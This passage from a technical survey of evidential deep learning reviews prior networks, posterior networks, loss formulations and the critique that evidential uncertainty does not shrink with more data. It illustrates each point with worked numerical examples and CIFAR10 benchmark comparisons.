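Sensoy and colleagues train only on labelled examples, so nothing in their loss directly controls the evidence for unfamiliar inputs. The prior networks of Malinin and Gales also train on out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. The designer specifies a target for every training input, which is a narrow Dirichlet distribution near the correct corner for a labelled example and a flat one for an OOD example. The loss is

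average of KL(target ‖ output) over labelled examples + γ × average of KL(flat ‖ output) over OOD examples

where "output" is the network's Dirichlet distribution and γ is the weight of the OOD examples. In the original version, the designer also chooses the target's total concentration and moves a little probability from the correct class to the others, because targets exactly at a corner make optimisation difficult.

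The true distribution of unfamiliar inputs is unknown, so Malinin and Gales suggest either generating OOD examples at the edge of the training data or taking them from a different dataset. Relying on these substitutes is the most questionable part of the method, because a network that has learned to output a flat Dirichlet for photographs of house numbers may not do so for X-rays.

One of their experiments shows that the extra training can make the width of Q informative. They added strong noise to handwritten digits and tried to distinguish them from characters of other alphabets. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a random unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. Noise lowered the score for the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction from 98.8% to 58.4%. The score for the differential entropy of the prior network's output,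 which measures how spread out a density is, stayed at 99.8%. But mutual information, another common measure of epistemic uncertainty, scored only 22.3% on the same network, much worse than guessing.

The direction of the divergence also matters. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) uses target Dirichlets with parameter β + 1 for the correct class and 1 for every other class, and suggests β = 100. Suppose there are two classes, and a group of indistinguishable images has θ = (½, ½). Half of these images have the target Dir(101, 1) and half have Dir(1, 101), but the network must give them all the same output.

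The forward divergence, KL(target ‖ output), is large when the output has little density where a target has a lot, so the best output covers both ends of the line segment. For these targets it is about Beta(0.21, 0.21), which has a standard deviation of 0.42 and most of its mass near 0 and 1. Minimizing the reverse divergence, KL(output ‖ target), averages the targets' log densities, which is the same as averaging their parameters. The best output is then Beta(51, 51), with a standard deviation of 0.05.

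When an input is a known toss-up between classes, forward training can report aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic. Malinin and Gales observed this error on artificial data with three overlapping classes. After forward training, measured epistemic uncertainty was higher along the boundaries between classes than outside the data. After reverse training, it was high outside the data, as intended.

The reverse divergence also improved accuracy. On CIFAR10, the error rate was 14.7% with the forward divergence and 7.5% with the reverse, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network and 6.6% for an ensemble of five. The forward divergence had given better accuracy in the original paper, but there the loss could include an additional cross-entropy term. The reverse divergence does not need this term, although the user still chooses β, γ and the OOD data.

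### Learning from an ensemble

*Regression Prior Networks* (2020) notes that a prior network predicts only about as well as a single ordinary network, which is typically worse than an ensemble. One remedy is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The user first trains an ensemble and records each member's vector of class probabilities for every training input. A single network then learns to output a Dirichlet distribution that gives those vectors a high density:

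loss = −Σ_m log Dir(θ_m; α)

where θ_m is the prediction of member m. This removes the need for hand-made targets, because the loss uses actual samples from the second-order distribution that the network should reproduce. It is equivalent, on average, to minimising the forward divergence, and Malinin and Gales consider that direction sensible when such samples are available.

Distillation still requires training the ensemble. Ulmer and colleagues describe a variant by Fathullah and Gales that needs less computation. The imitating network shares its early layers with a single teacher, and random noise makes the teacher's predictions vary. In both versions, the user chooses the source of variation in the teacher's predictions, and the Dirichlet distribution can be no better than that variation.

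### Posterior networks

Posterior networks, which Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, get their pseudo-counts from a model of where the training data lie. They work in four steps, as Ulmer and colleagues explain:

1. An encoder network turns the input x into a short list of features z.
2. For each class k, a density model estimates p(z | k), which is high where training examples of that class are common.
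3. The method multiplies this density by N_k, the number of training examples in class k.
4. It adds the result to a uniform prior, so that α_k = 1 + N_k × p(z | k).

The density models are normalizing flows, which transform a simple Gaussian into a complicated distribution through reversible steps. A density must integrate to one, so it cannot be high everywhere. An ordinary output layer has no such constraint, so it can produce any amount of evidence for inputs far from the training data.

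Suppose each of three classes has 1,000 training examples. If the class densities at some input are 0.2, 0.01 and 0, the pseudo-counts are 200, 10 and 0, and adding 1 to each gives the output Dir(201, 11, 1). If all three densities are 0.00001, each pseudo-count is 0.01 and the output is almost flat. Training requires no OOD data.

These pseudo-counts are not real counts, because they are computed from densities, which depend on the scale and number of the features. Doubling the scale of one feature halves every density, and therefore every pseudo-count, without changing the data. Like the last-layer Laplace approximation, the method also cannot detect an unfamiliar image if the encoder gives it the same features as a familiar one.

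A later version, the natural posterior network, uses one density for all classes. It multiplies this density by a "certainty budget" to get the total number of pseudo-counts, and a separate output layer divides them among the classes. The budget can equal the number of training examples, but Charpentier and colleagues suggest a formula that depends only on the number of features, H:

log N_H = ½ [ H log(2π) + log(H + 1) ]

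With 16 features, the budget is about ten million, however small the training set. Densities become very small in many dimensions, so even a budget this large can give an input only a few pseudo-counts. If the features followed a standard Gaussian, the densest point would receive √17, or about four. The formula keeps the numbers in a workable range, but it makes the width of Q depend on the number of features, which the user must choose along with the density model, the budget and the loss.

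### Averaging inside or outside the loss

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, classify training losses by where they average over θ. Let L(y, θ) be an ordinary loss for predicting θ when the label is y. The two possibilities are

inner loss: L( y, E_Q[θ] )

outer loss: E_Q[ L(y, θ) ]

An inner loss scores the mean of the class probabilities, while an outer loss scores each possible θ and then averages the scores. With the logarithmic loss, the inner version is log α₀ − log α_y, where α_y is the parameter of the correct class. The outer version is ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of log Γ. Sensoy and colleagues rejected both and chose a squared-error loss, which is an outer loss. The main loss of a posterior network is also an outer loss.

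The table compares three Dirichlet distributions with the same mean, for an example whose correct label is class 1.

| Dirichlet parameters | Inner log loss | Outer log loss | Inner squared error | Outer squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.288 | 0.466 | 0.097 | 0.280 |
| (9, 2, 1) | 0.288 | 0.302 | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| (90, 20, 10) | 0.288 | 0.289 | 0.097 | 0.101 |

The inner losses are identical in all three rows, so they do not determine α₀. The outer losses fall as α₀ rises, so for any given mean they are lowest for the narrowest distribution. Neither kind of loss makes the width of Q depend on the number of similar examples.

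Most methods therefore add a regulariser, a term that pulls Q towards a flat distribution. Jürgens and colleagues interpret its weight λ as setting a budget for the total epistemic uncertainty over the training examples. With an inner loss, the regulariser can select the widest distribution that still has the preferred mean. With an outer loss, the regulariser trades off against the loss, so λ directly affects the result.

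### One target behind several losses

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, show that several losses with different justifications are the same. Start with the outer logarithmic loss and penalise the divergence from a flat distribution:

E_Q[−log θ_y] + λ KL( Q ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) )

Now consider a target Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are all 1, except that the correct class has 1 + ν, with ν = 1/λ. Its density is proportional to θ_y^ν, so its logarithm is ν log θ_y plus a constant. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

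λ KL( Q ‖ target ) = E_Q[−log θ_y] + λ KL( Q ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) ) + constant

Minimising the original loss therefore means matching the target. With λ = 0.01, the target's concentration parameters are 101 for the correct class and 1 for each of the others, exactly as in a reverse prior network with β = 100. Posterior networks add a reward for the entropy of Q instead of a penalty for its divergence from the reference distribution, but the two terms differ only by a constant when that distribution is flat. Belief matching, derived from variational inference, is another case of the same loss.

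Inputs with the same features can have different labels. Averaging over those labels, as in the example with two classes, gives a single target for each input:

Dir(1 + νθ₁, …, 1 + νθ_K)

where θ is the true vector of class probabilities. If θ is (0.75, 0.17, 0.08), the target is about Dir(76, 18, 9) when λ = 0.01, and about Dir(8.5, 2.7, 1.8) when λ = 0.1. The total concentration of the target is K + 1/λ. The user chooses it by choosing λ, and the size of the training set does not enter, which is the starting point for much of the criticism of EDL.

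The equivalence has limits. The forward divergence leads to a mixture of Dirichlet distributions instead of a single one. Shen and colleagues include squared error by treating the label as a Gaussian observation of θ, but the target then has no simple formula. Their result also does not quite cover the original loss, because they apply the penalty to the whole Dirichlet distribution, whereas Sensoy and colleagues exempt evidence for the correct class. For α = (9, 2, 1) with class 1 correct, the penalty at full weight is 1.77 without the exemption and 0.27 with it.

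The real differences between the methods it does cover are the likelihood, the prior, the use of OOD data and the way the network produces α. Shen and colleagues found that neither OOD training data nor density models gave a clear advantage on real images. In their experiments, the method using OOD data was sensitive to the network's design, and density models could perform poorly even with a moderate number of features.

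### Flexible evidential deep learning

More recent variants each change one part of the method. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) replaces the Dirichlet distribution. Yoon and Kim trained a standard evidential network on a mixture of clean and ambiguous handwritten digits, then showed it pictures of clothing. Its epistemic uncertainty for the ambiguous digits overlapped heavily with its uncertainty for the clothing, and was high even for some clean digits. They suspect that the Dirichlet distribution is too restrictive.

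Their network outputs α as before, along with a probability vector p and a positive number τ. Together these define a mixture:

Q = Σ_k p_k × Dir(α with τ added to α_k)

Suppose α = (1, 1, 1), τ = 20 and p = (½, ½, 0). Q is then an equal mixture of Dir(21, 1, 1) and Dir(1, 21, 1). This represents a belief that the input either clearly belongs to class 1 or clearly belongs to class 2, with both cases equally likely. A single Dirichlet distribution with parameters of at least 1, as in the method of Sensoy and colleagues, cannot have two separate peaks. If τ = 1 and p_k = α_k/α₀, the mixture reduces to the ordinary Dir(α).

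The mean of the mixture is a weighted average of two predictions:

E[θ_k] = [α₀/(α₀ + τ)] × (α_k/α₀) + [τ/(α₀ + τ)] × p_k

The first prediction is the same as a standard evidential network's, and the second is the softmax output p. A larger τ gives more weight to p. The loss is the expected squared error under the mixture, plus the squared distance between p and the label. Yoon and Kim drop the penalty on misleading evidence and instead limit how strongly parts of the network can respond to small changes in their inputs. They therefore have no penalty weight to tune, but they still chose to weight the two loss terms equally.

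Yoon and Kim report that the new network separates clean digits, ambiguous digits and clothing, and that its epistemic uncertainty falls with more data. The added flexibility may well help in practice, but training on labels does not directly test whether the peaks are in the right places. The expected squared error depends only on the mean and variances of Q, so two distributions that share these have the same loss, whether they have one peak or two. The extra term trains p like an ordinary classifier.

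### Plug-in losses

In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) instead simplify the loss by replacing the outer loss with the corresponding inner one, so that the user can apply a standard loss to the mean prediction. They aim to make training easier to implement and analyse, especially for small devices that have to work quickly.

They prove that, for sufficiently smooth losses, the difference between the two versions shrinks at least as fast as 1/(α₀ + 1). For squared error, the difference is exactly the variance term, which is 0.031 for α = (9, 2, 1) and 0.003 for (90, 20, 10). On recordings of short spoken commands, the simpler losses gave about the same accuracy as standard EDL and worked about as well for deciding which predictions to withhold.

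The approximation is good when there is a lot of evidence and worst when there is little, which is when the width of Q matters most. Dropping the variance term also removes some of the information that could determine α₀. How much α₀ can still vary depends on the output layer. If α_k = e_k + 1, a confident prediction always comes with a lot of reported evidence. For example, a mean of 0.99 for one of three classes requires α₀ to be at least 200, because each of the other two parameters is at least 1.

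If α_k = e_k, with no added constant, that link disappears. Hayta and colleagues include this case because it makes the ordinary softmax classifier a member of their family, with α_k = exp(z_k). They do not call K/α₀ vacuity in this case because it can exceed 1. For the parameters (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), for example, it is 2.5. Including softmax in the family does not give the scale of its logits any meaning beyond what the loss gives it.

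### A generalised Bayesian derivation

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, aim to show what each ingredient of EDL corresponds to in Bayesian inference. They write the output as

α_k = e_k + W a_k

where a is the base rate, a vector of class probabilities to use when there is no evidence, and W is the strength of that prior. Vacuity becomes W/α₀. The original method sets W = K and a_k = 1/K, which adds 1 to each class.

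The training target comes from a tempered version of Bayes' rule, which raises the likelihood of a label to a power τ before multiplying it by the prior. (This τ is unrelated to the one in flexible EDL.) Each label then adds τ instead of 1 to the parameter of its class. Approximating this tempered posterior by variational inference gives the outer logarithmic loss with a penalty weight of λ = 1/τ, so a weight of 0.01 counts every training label as 100 labels. Replacing the logarithmic loss with squared error gives the type of loss that Sensoy and colleagues used.

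Suppose there are 1,000 classes and the network outputs 50 units of evidence for one of them and none for the others. With W = 1,000, the mean probability of that class is 51/1,050, or about 0.05. With W = 2, which Jøsang and colleagues recommend as a weak prior, it is about 0.96. With many classes, the original setting therefore has the same weakness as the uniform prior has with real counts.

Liu and colleagues and Hayta and colleagues also describe several earlier variants, which change different parts of the method.

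| Variant | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| R-EDL | Makes W adjustable and drops the variance term | The fixed W = K is restrictive |
| I-EDL | Adds a term based on Fisher information | To prevent excessive confidence |
| RED | Encourages more evidence for correctly classified examples | To keep examples from getting stuck at zero evidence |
| MERIT | Sets the base rate to the class frequencies in the training data | Some classes are more common than others |
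| Re-EDL | Drops the penalty on misleading evidence | To recognise unfamiliar inputs better |

RED addresses a problem with using ReLU in the output layer. ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs, so if it sets all the evidence for an example to zero, the network learns nothing from that example.

The Bayesian derivation puts these variants in a common notation and shows which assumption each one changes, but it does less to justify trusting the width of Q. In an ordinary Bayesian update, evidence accumulates with more observations. Here the target for each example contains one label, multiplied by a strength τ that the user chooses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting uncertainty does not shrink to zero even with unlimited data.

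## Whether evidential training measures lack of knowledge

A second-order distribution that represents what a learner does not know should narrow as relevant labels accumulate, as the posterior from class counts does. An evidential network learns the width of its second-order distribution Q by minimising a loss, and critics argue that the usual losses do not make this width depend on the amount of data.

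### A coin with no features

Bengs and colleagues make the case with repeated tosses of one coin, so that every label bears on the same θ, the probability of heads. The learner chooses Q to minimise an outer loss, which averages an ordinary loss L(θ, y) over Q. If L is convex in θ, as the log loss and squared error are, Jensen's inequality gives

L( E_Q[θ], y ) ≤ E_Q[ L(θ, y) ]

Moving all of Q's mass to its mean therefore never raises the loss, whichever way the coin lands. Suppose three of four tosses land heads. The average log loss for several choices of Q is then:

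| Q | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 1.00 |
| Posterior from a uniform prior, Beta(4, 2) | 0.66 |
| Same mean but narrower, Beta(40, 20) | 0.59 |
| All mass at ⅔ | 0.58 |
| All mass at ¾ | 0.56 |

The best Q has all its mass at the observed share of heads, and the correct posterior does clearly worse. All five losses would be the same for 300 heads in 400 tosses, because the average loss depends only on the share of heads. After a single toss that lands heads, the best Q has all its mass at θ = 1, which describes a coin that can only land heads.

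Bengs and colleagues observe that an outer loss would suit a learner that had to predict with a θ drawn at random from Q. Such a learner would do better to predict the mean every time. They also identify a more basic obstacle, which is that estimating a distribution from data normally requires samples from it. Samples from Q would be values of θ, but the coin has only one θ and the learner sees only heads and tails. They conclude that learning Q has to be Bayesian and needs a prior.

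### One prior for every label

Most evidential methods introduce a prior by adding a penalty, λ KL(Q ‖ flat), to the loss for each label. This rules out a point mass, whose divergence from the flat distribution is infinite. The penalty's effect also depends on how it enters the loss.

Suppose an input has n labels, of which n_k belong to class k. With the log loss, the Q that minimises the total is a Dirichlet distribution in either of these cases:

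penalty added for every label: α_k = 1 + (n_k/n)/λ

penalty added once for the whole sample: α_k = 1 + n_k/λ

With λ = 1, the second formula is the ordinary posterior from counts. The first formula, which evidential training uses, depends on the class shares but not on the total number of labels, because the loss and the penalty both grow in proportion to that number. Bengs and colleagues describe this as having one prior per training example instead of one for the dataset, so the prior's influence does not shrink as labels are added.

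The next table compares the posterior from a uniform prior with the best Q under a penalty of λ = 0.01 for every label.

| Tosses | Heads | Posterior from counts | Standard deviation | Best Q with the penalty | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Beta(2, 1) | 0.24 | Beta(101, 1) | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9 | Beta(10, 2) | 0.10 | Beta(91, 11) | 0.03 |
| 100 | 90 | Beta(91, 11) | 0.03 | Beta(91, 11) | 0.03 |
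| 10,000 | 9,000 | Beta(9001, 1001) | 0.003 | Beta(91, 11) | 0.03 |

The two agree at 100 tosses, which is 1/λ. With fewer tosses the evidential answer is too narrow, and with more it is too wide. It is also narrower after one toss than after 10,000, because the share of heads after a single toss is always 0 or 1.

For classifiers with features, a flexible network fully trained on unlimited data reaches the target that Shen and colleagues derived, Dir(α_prior + θ/λ), where α_prior is usually a vector of ones. For θ = (0.9, 0.1) and λ = 0.01, this is Dir(91, 11). With only one label per image, a network that memorised its training set would output Dir(101, 1) or Dir(1, 101) for each training image. Its predictions would be worse, but its total concentration would still be 102.

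This exact formula requires the log loss. With squared error and two classes, the best unrestricted Q is a bell curve centred on the true probability and cut off at 0 and 1. If λ = 0.01, its standard deviation is about 0.05 for a fair coin, again at any sample size. So the width depends on the loss as well as λ. Bengs and colleagues find this questionable, since a learner's knowledge of a coin should not depend on the loss used to score its predictions.

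The best Q is also independent of sample size under any loss that averages a separate score for each example. Copying every label at an input leaves the average, and therefore the best Q, unchanged, whereas twice as many independent labels should narrow Q by a factor of about 1.4. Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to scoring each example separately. In their account, comparing Q with a single label cannot show whether Q is suitably wide, because the right width depends on how much data the learner has already seen.

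They consider making λ smaller as the sample grows. For the coin, λ = 1/n gives exactly the posterior from counts, but they note that someone outside the learner is then setting its uncertainty. When inputs have features, no single λ can give every second-order distribution the right width, because an image in a crowded region of the data has many relevant neighbours and an unusual image has few.

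### A correction to the original proofs

The original paper required that, under a suitable loss, expected uncertainty fall as tosses accumulate and Q converge to a point at the true θ. Without a penalty, the first requirement fails because the uncertainty starts at zero and so cannot fall. Bengs and colleagues also argued that too large a penalty weight λ violates the second requirement and too small a λ violates the first.

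Shen and colleagues found that both proofs about λ wrongly set the differential entropy of a point mass to 0, when it is minus infinity. A uniform distribution on an interval of width w has entropy log w, which falls without limit as w shrinks. After the correction, the theorem about small λ no longer holds as stated, because no positive λ makes a point mass optimal. The conclusion about large λ becomes stronger, because Q does not converge to a point mass for any fixed positive λ.

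The original simulation doesn't show a constant width either. For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, the average entropy of the best Q fell from 6.5 bits at 100 tosses to 4.9 bits at 1,000, so Q became about √10 times narrower, as a posterior would. This suggests the simulation added the penalty once to the whole sample. The criticism of evidential training therefore rests on the corrected theory and on later experiments.

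### What trained networks do

A real network shares its weights across inputs, and its training may stop far from the best solution, so it may not behave as the theory predicts. Shen and colleagues trained several evidential classifiers on datasets of different sizes and measured their average epistemic uncertainty on held-out data. Accuracy improved as the training set grew, but epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. They found similar behaviour on an artificial problem with three clusters of points.

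They also found that the measured aleatoric uncertainty changes with λ, although it should depend only on the true class probabilities. A common measure of aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of θ under Q, and the formula for the target makes this average depend on λ. For true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 in natural-log units, but the average under the target is 0.34 when λ = 0.01 and 0.41 when λ = 0.1. A small λ keeps this error small, but only by making Q narrow regardless of the amount of data.

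### Retraining on fresh data

To say that Q has the wrong width, one needs a standard for the right one. A Bayesian would compare Q with a posterior, but that requires agreement on a prior. Jürgens and colleagues propose a standard that needs no prior, which they call the reference distribution. For a given input, sample size and type of classifier:

1. Draw a new training set of size N from the process that generates the data.
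2. Train an ordinary classifier on it and record the class probabilities it predicts for the input.
3. Repeat with new training sets. The distribution of the recorded predictions is the reference distribution.

For a coin, the classifier would predict the share of heads in its training set. If θ is 0.9, that share has a standard deviation of 0.03 over fresh sets of 100 tosses and 0.003 over sets of 10,000, which matches the posterior from counts. In small samples, the two no longer match. With one toss, the reference distribution puts 90% of its mass at 1 and the rest at 0, which is not a sensible belief after a single toss.

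The reference distribution depends on the network's design, the loss and the optimiser, so Jürgens and colleagues do not regard it as the true epistemic uncertainty. It can also be narrow around the wrong answer, since a classifier that is too simple may make the same mistake on every new dataset. It is still a reasonable standard for a method meant to estimate how uncertain a trained classifier's prediction is.

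They first confirm that an inner loss without a penalty leaves the width of a Dirichlet distribution arbitrary. Second, they prove that for an outer loss without a penalty, if the network is flexible enough, a point mass at each training input is a minimiser. This extends the coin result to classifiers with features, to regression and to counts. Third, they prove that with a penalty, for every data-generating process there is some λ and some input for which Q differs from the reference distribution.

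The last theorem shows only that some λ fails. Its proof picks one small enough to force Q to be too narrow. But a λ that gives the right width at one sample size gives the wrong width at another, because the reference distribution normally narrows as N grows, while the fixed target of Shen and colleagues does not.

An experiment shows the effect in small networks. Jürgens and colleagues generated binary labels whose true probability was

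θ(x) = 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx)

They drew x uniformly from the interval between 0 and 0.5, where θ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and examined predictions for x from 0 to 1. For training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, they approximated the reference distribution by training an ordinary network on each of 100 newly drawn datasets. They compared this distribution with the output of evidential networks, which had the same two hidden layers but predicted the two parameters of a Beta distribution.

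Without a penalty, the outer loss produced a distribution concentrated almost at a single point. A penalty of λ = 0.01 widened it, but it still differed substantially from the reference distribution, especially where there were no training data. The formula for the target helps explain this difference, because it doesn't depend on the number of training examples. At x = 0.25, where the true probability is 0.9, the target is Beta(91, 11) for both 100 and 1,000 examples. The mismatch outside the training interval is weaker evidence against EDL, because there the reference distribution also depends on how ordinary networks happen to extrapolate.

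They then tried six values of λ from 0 to 0.5 and measured the Wasserstein distance to the reference distribution. This is the average distance probability mass would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was fairly high both inside and outside the training interval, and changing λ did not alter the pattern much.

In a second experiment, they trained networks 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, with different starting weights. With the outer loss and no penalty, the average Beta parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, as expected if the optimum is a point. With the inner loss, the parameters varied widely between runs. Adding a penalty slowed the growth and reduced the variation. The penalty therefore helps stabilise training, but it does so by imposing a width on the Beta distribution.

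### Total concentration as an energy score

Evidential networks often recognise unfamiliar inputs well, which is surprising if α₀ does not measure how much data support a prediction. Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing these networks with a method that is not meant to represent epistemic uncertainty, proposed in *Energy-based out-of-distribution detection* (W. Liu, Wang, Owens and Li, 2020).

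An ordinary classifier with logits z_k has an "energy" for each input:

energy = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The energy-based method trains the classifier to predict labels while keeping the energy below one threshold for familiar inputs and above another for unfamiliar ones. If α_k = exp(z_k), the energy is −log α₀. With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, the evidential target for a familiar input has a total concentration of 10,010, so its energy is about −9.2. A flat Dirichlet has an energy of about −2.3. Prior networks also train on OOD examples, so they do nearly the same thing as the energy-based method, with λ and the prior setting the two thresholds.

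Two experiments support this interpretation. Shen and colleagues trained evidential classifiers on CIFAR10 with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, and tested them on four sets of unfamiliar images. Smaller values of λ always improved detection. This makes sense if a large gap in energy helps to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. But choosing λ this way would be strange if the goal were to measure knowledge, because the best setting is the one that gives familiar images the most evidence.

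The other experiment replaced the Dirichlet-based loss with the squared distance between log α and the log of a fixed target, which was 1 + 1/λ for the correct class and 1 for the others. This loss does not average over Q and has no Bayesian derivation. The resulting networks detected unfamiliar and ambiguous images about as well as those trained with the Dirichlet-based loss.

The comparison is less complete for methods that never see OOD examples, since nothing in their loss raises the energy of unfamiliar inputs. Belief matching, which uses neither OOD examples nor a density model, could not separate the three clusters in the artificial problem from the empty space around them. But on CIFAR10 it detected house numbers very well. That success must come partly from the features the network learns, which the theory of the loss does not explain.

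### Is it enough to rank inputs?

Defenders can reply that most applications never use the absolute width of Q. To detect unfamiliar images, a classifier only has to give them higher uncertainty than familiar ones. Jürgens and colleagues accept this and think it probably explains why EDL performs well on such tasks. Shen and colleagues regard evidential methods as efficient tools for OOD detection, as long as users don't treat the score as a faithful measure of epistemic uncertainty.

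This is a good defence of EDL as a heuristic. An evidential network needs only one pass per prediction, and on some benchmarks it separates familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly. But its ranking is not always reliable. Shen and colleagues used the same detection score as Malinin and Gales, on which guessing gives 50%. With CIFAR10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, belief matching scored 97.5%. The natural posterior network scored 17.8% with mutual information as the uncertainty measure and 67.0% with differential entropy. The same Q can therefore rank inputs worse or better than guessing, depending on the uncertainty measure.

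Some failures come from details of the network. Earlier results varied widely on how well reverse prior networks detect unfamiliar images, and Shen and colleagues traced much of the conflict to batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales a network's internal values. Removing it improved detection. When they trained a posterior network with only two features, its density model correctly assigned low density to empty regions, but the encoder had placed the unfamiliar images among the familiar ones.

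Comparing familiar inputs with each other is a harder problem for the theory. Under the target with λ = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.05 for an input with θ = (0.5, 0.5), 0.03 for one with θ = (0.9, 0.1), and 0.01 for one with θ = (1, 0). A posterior from counts also tends to be wider near ½, but it narrows as labels accumulate, so a well-studied toss-up can have less epistemic uncertainty than a rare input whose label is obvious. With λ fixed, the width of the evidential target depends only on θ. Someone using this width to choose which images to label next would keep paying for labels on known toss-ups, where another label adds little information.

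The ranking defence therefore works best for telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, where a user can check it on suitable examples. It does not help with decisions that depend on the width itself, such as whether another label is worth paying for.

### The generalised Bayesian defence

Liu and colleagues defend EDL with the generalised Bayesian derivation from the previous section, which relies on a theorem by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker. They correctly show that minimising the average loss under Q plus Q's divergence from a prior gives a posterior with exp(−L) in place of the usual likelihood.

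However, this posterior uses the label of only one training example. When several examples share the same features, the network learns a compromise between their separate posteriors instead of adding their labels together, as Bayes' rule would.

Liu and colleagues accept that the uncertainty does not vanish, and argue that EDL measures distributional rather than epistemic uncertainty. They say epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the network's weights, and that EDL ignores this uncertainty by using a single trained network.

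They support the distinction with a calculation and an experiment. For large α₀, the mutual information between the label and θ is approximately

(K − 1) / (2α₀)

The variances of the class probabilities also shrink in proportion to 1/α₀, as vacuity does. On handwritten digits and CIFAR10, the three measures moved together as α₀ changed. All three rose as CIFAR10 images were corrupted more severely with snow, brightness changes, pixelation or noise. Disagreement within an ensemble followed a different pattern.

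The agreement between the three measures is not strong evidence, because all are computed from the same Dirichlet parameters and, for a given mean, all fall as α₀ rises. They would agree even if the network had learned a meaningless α₀. The measures' rise with corruption is more informative, since it shows that α₀ responds to unusual images. The contrast with the ensemble supports the critics as much as the defenders, because both sides now say that EDL measures something other than uncertainty about the trained model.

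Whatever the uncertainty is called, a distribution over θ that ignores the amount of data cannot show how much more data would help. If "distributional uncertainty" means only how unusual an input looks, the two sides mostly agree, and the question becomes how well EDL detects unusual inputs.

Results on this question are good but mixed. Liu and colleagues trained their own version on CIFAR10 and measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 is perfect. With vacuity as the measure of uncertainty, their version scored 92.6 against house numbers, compared with 85.0 for R-EDL and 79.1 for the original method. Against CIFAR100, which has similar photographs in 100 other categories, it scored 85.4, below R-EDL's 87.7. Its scores varied by five or six points between runs, while R-EDL's varied by about one point or less.

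### Variants whose uncertainty falls with more data

Yoon and Kim report that the epistemic uncertainty of flexible EDL decreases as training data are added, which they regard as faithful behaviour. If the result holds widely, it directly answers the complaint that evidential uncertainty stays constant.

Q can narrow as data grows and still have the wrong width. For a coin, going from 100 to 10,000 tosses should make Q about ten times narrower. If a method's standard deviation fell only from 0.10 to 0.09, Q would be far too wide at 10,000 tosses.

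The loss also gives no reason to expect the right rate of decrease. Flexible EDL uses an expected squared error without a divergence penalty, so Jensen's inequality applies again, and if the network could choose Q freely at each input, the best choice would be a point at any sample size. In practice, limits on how sharply the network can respond to its inputs prevent this, as does stopping training before the optimum. These limits may interact helpfully with the amount of data, but then the decrease depends on the network and its training, and users would have to check it for each new design.

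The proofs in Bengs and colleagues' first paper covered only the kinds of loss proposed by then, so a better loss remained possible. Their later work on scoring rules makes it much less likely that a loss computed from labels alone could solve the problem.

### Learning from networks that disagree

Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential training leaves out uncertainty about the trained model. If a different sample or training run could have produced a different classifier, the variation between those classifiers gives Q a meaning that does not depend on λ. A single evidential network can then learn this variation by distillation. Distillation supplies samples of θ, which avoids the problem that Bengs and colleagues identified.

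The variation can come from an ensemble or from random dropout in a single network. Shen and colleagues add a version based on the bootstrap, which resamples the data to measure how much an estimate changes. They train an ordinary classifier on each of 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the training examples, and distil all 100 into one network.

Distillation starts at a temperature of 5, which makes the classifiers' predictions less extreme, and gradually lowers it to 1. Without this schedule, training is not smooth.

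In an ordinary ensemble, every member trains on every image, so the members may agree on the training images simply because they have memorised the labels. With bootstrap resampling, about 20 of the 100 classifiers have not trained on a given image, so their predictions for it better reflect how uncertain its classification is.

In the experiments, the bootstrap version's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew, unlike that of the standard evidential methods. The table gives detection scores for networks trained on CIFAR10, averaged over five runs, with uncertainty measured by mutual information.

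| Method | House numbers | Clothing | Tiny ImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original EDL | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 |
| Belief matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Ensemble distillation | 95.8 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 95.7 |
| Dropout distillation | 89.1 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 90.3 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 98.2 |

The bootstrap version has the best average, at 94.9, but belief matching averages 94.3 and does best on two of the four datasets. Dropout distillation does worst, so distillation helps only if the variation it copies is informative. A user who cares only about detecting unfamiliar images would have little reason to do the extra computation the bootstrap requires on CIFAR10.

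Ensemble distillation has a larger advantage on CIFAR100, a harder task. It averaged 75.7 over the same kinds of unfamiliar images, against 70.6 for belief matching and 66.9 for the original EDL. Dropout distillation again did badly, averaging 58.8.

Shen and colleagues also tested how well total uncertainty identifies wrong predictions. On CIFAR100, with the highest mean probability as the score, bootstrap distillation reached 85.7, compared with 84.9 for the original EDL and 86.1 for the variant based on Fisher information. This test depends only on the mean prediction, so it doesn't measure the width of Q. Bootstrap distillation also improved accuracy to 65.4%, from 62.9% for the original EDL.

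The method's main drawback is that it takes much more computation to train than EDL, because the user has to train 100 classifiers before the final network. Each prediction still takes one pass, as in EDL. Shen and colleagues tried between 5 and 100 subsets and found that more subsets improved detection, particularly on CIFAR100.

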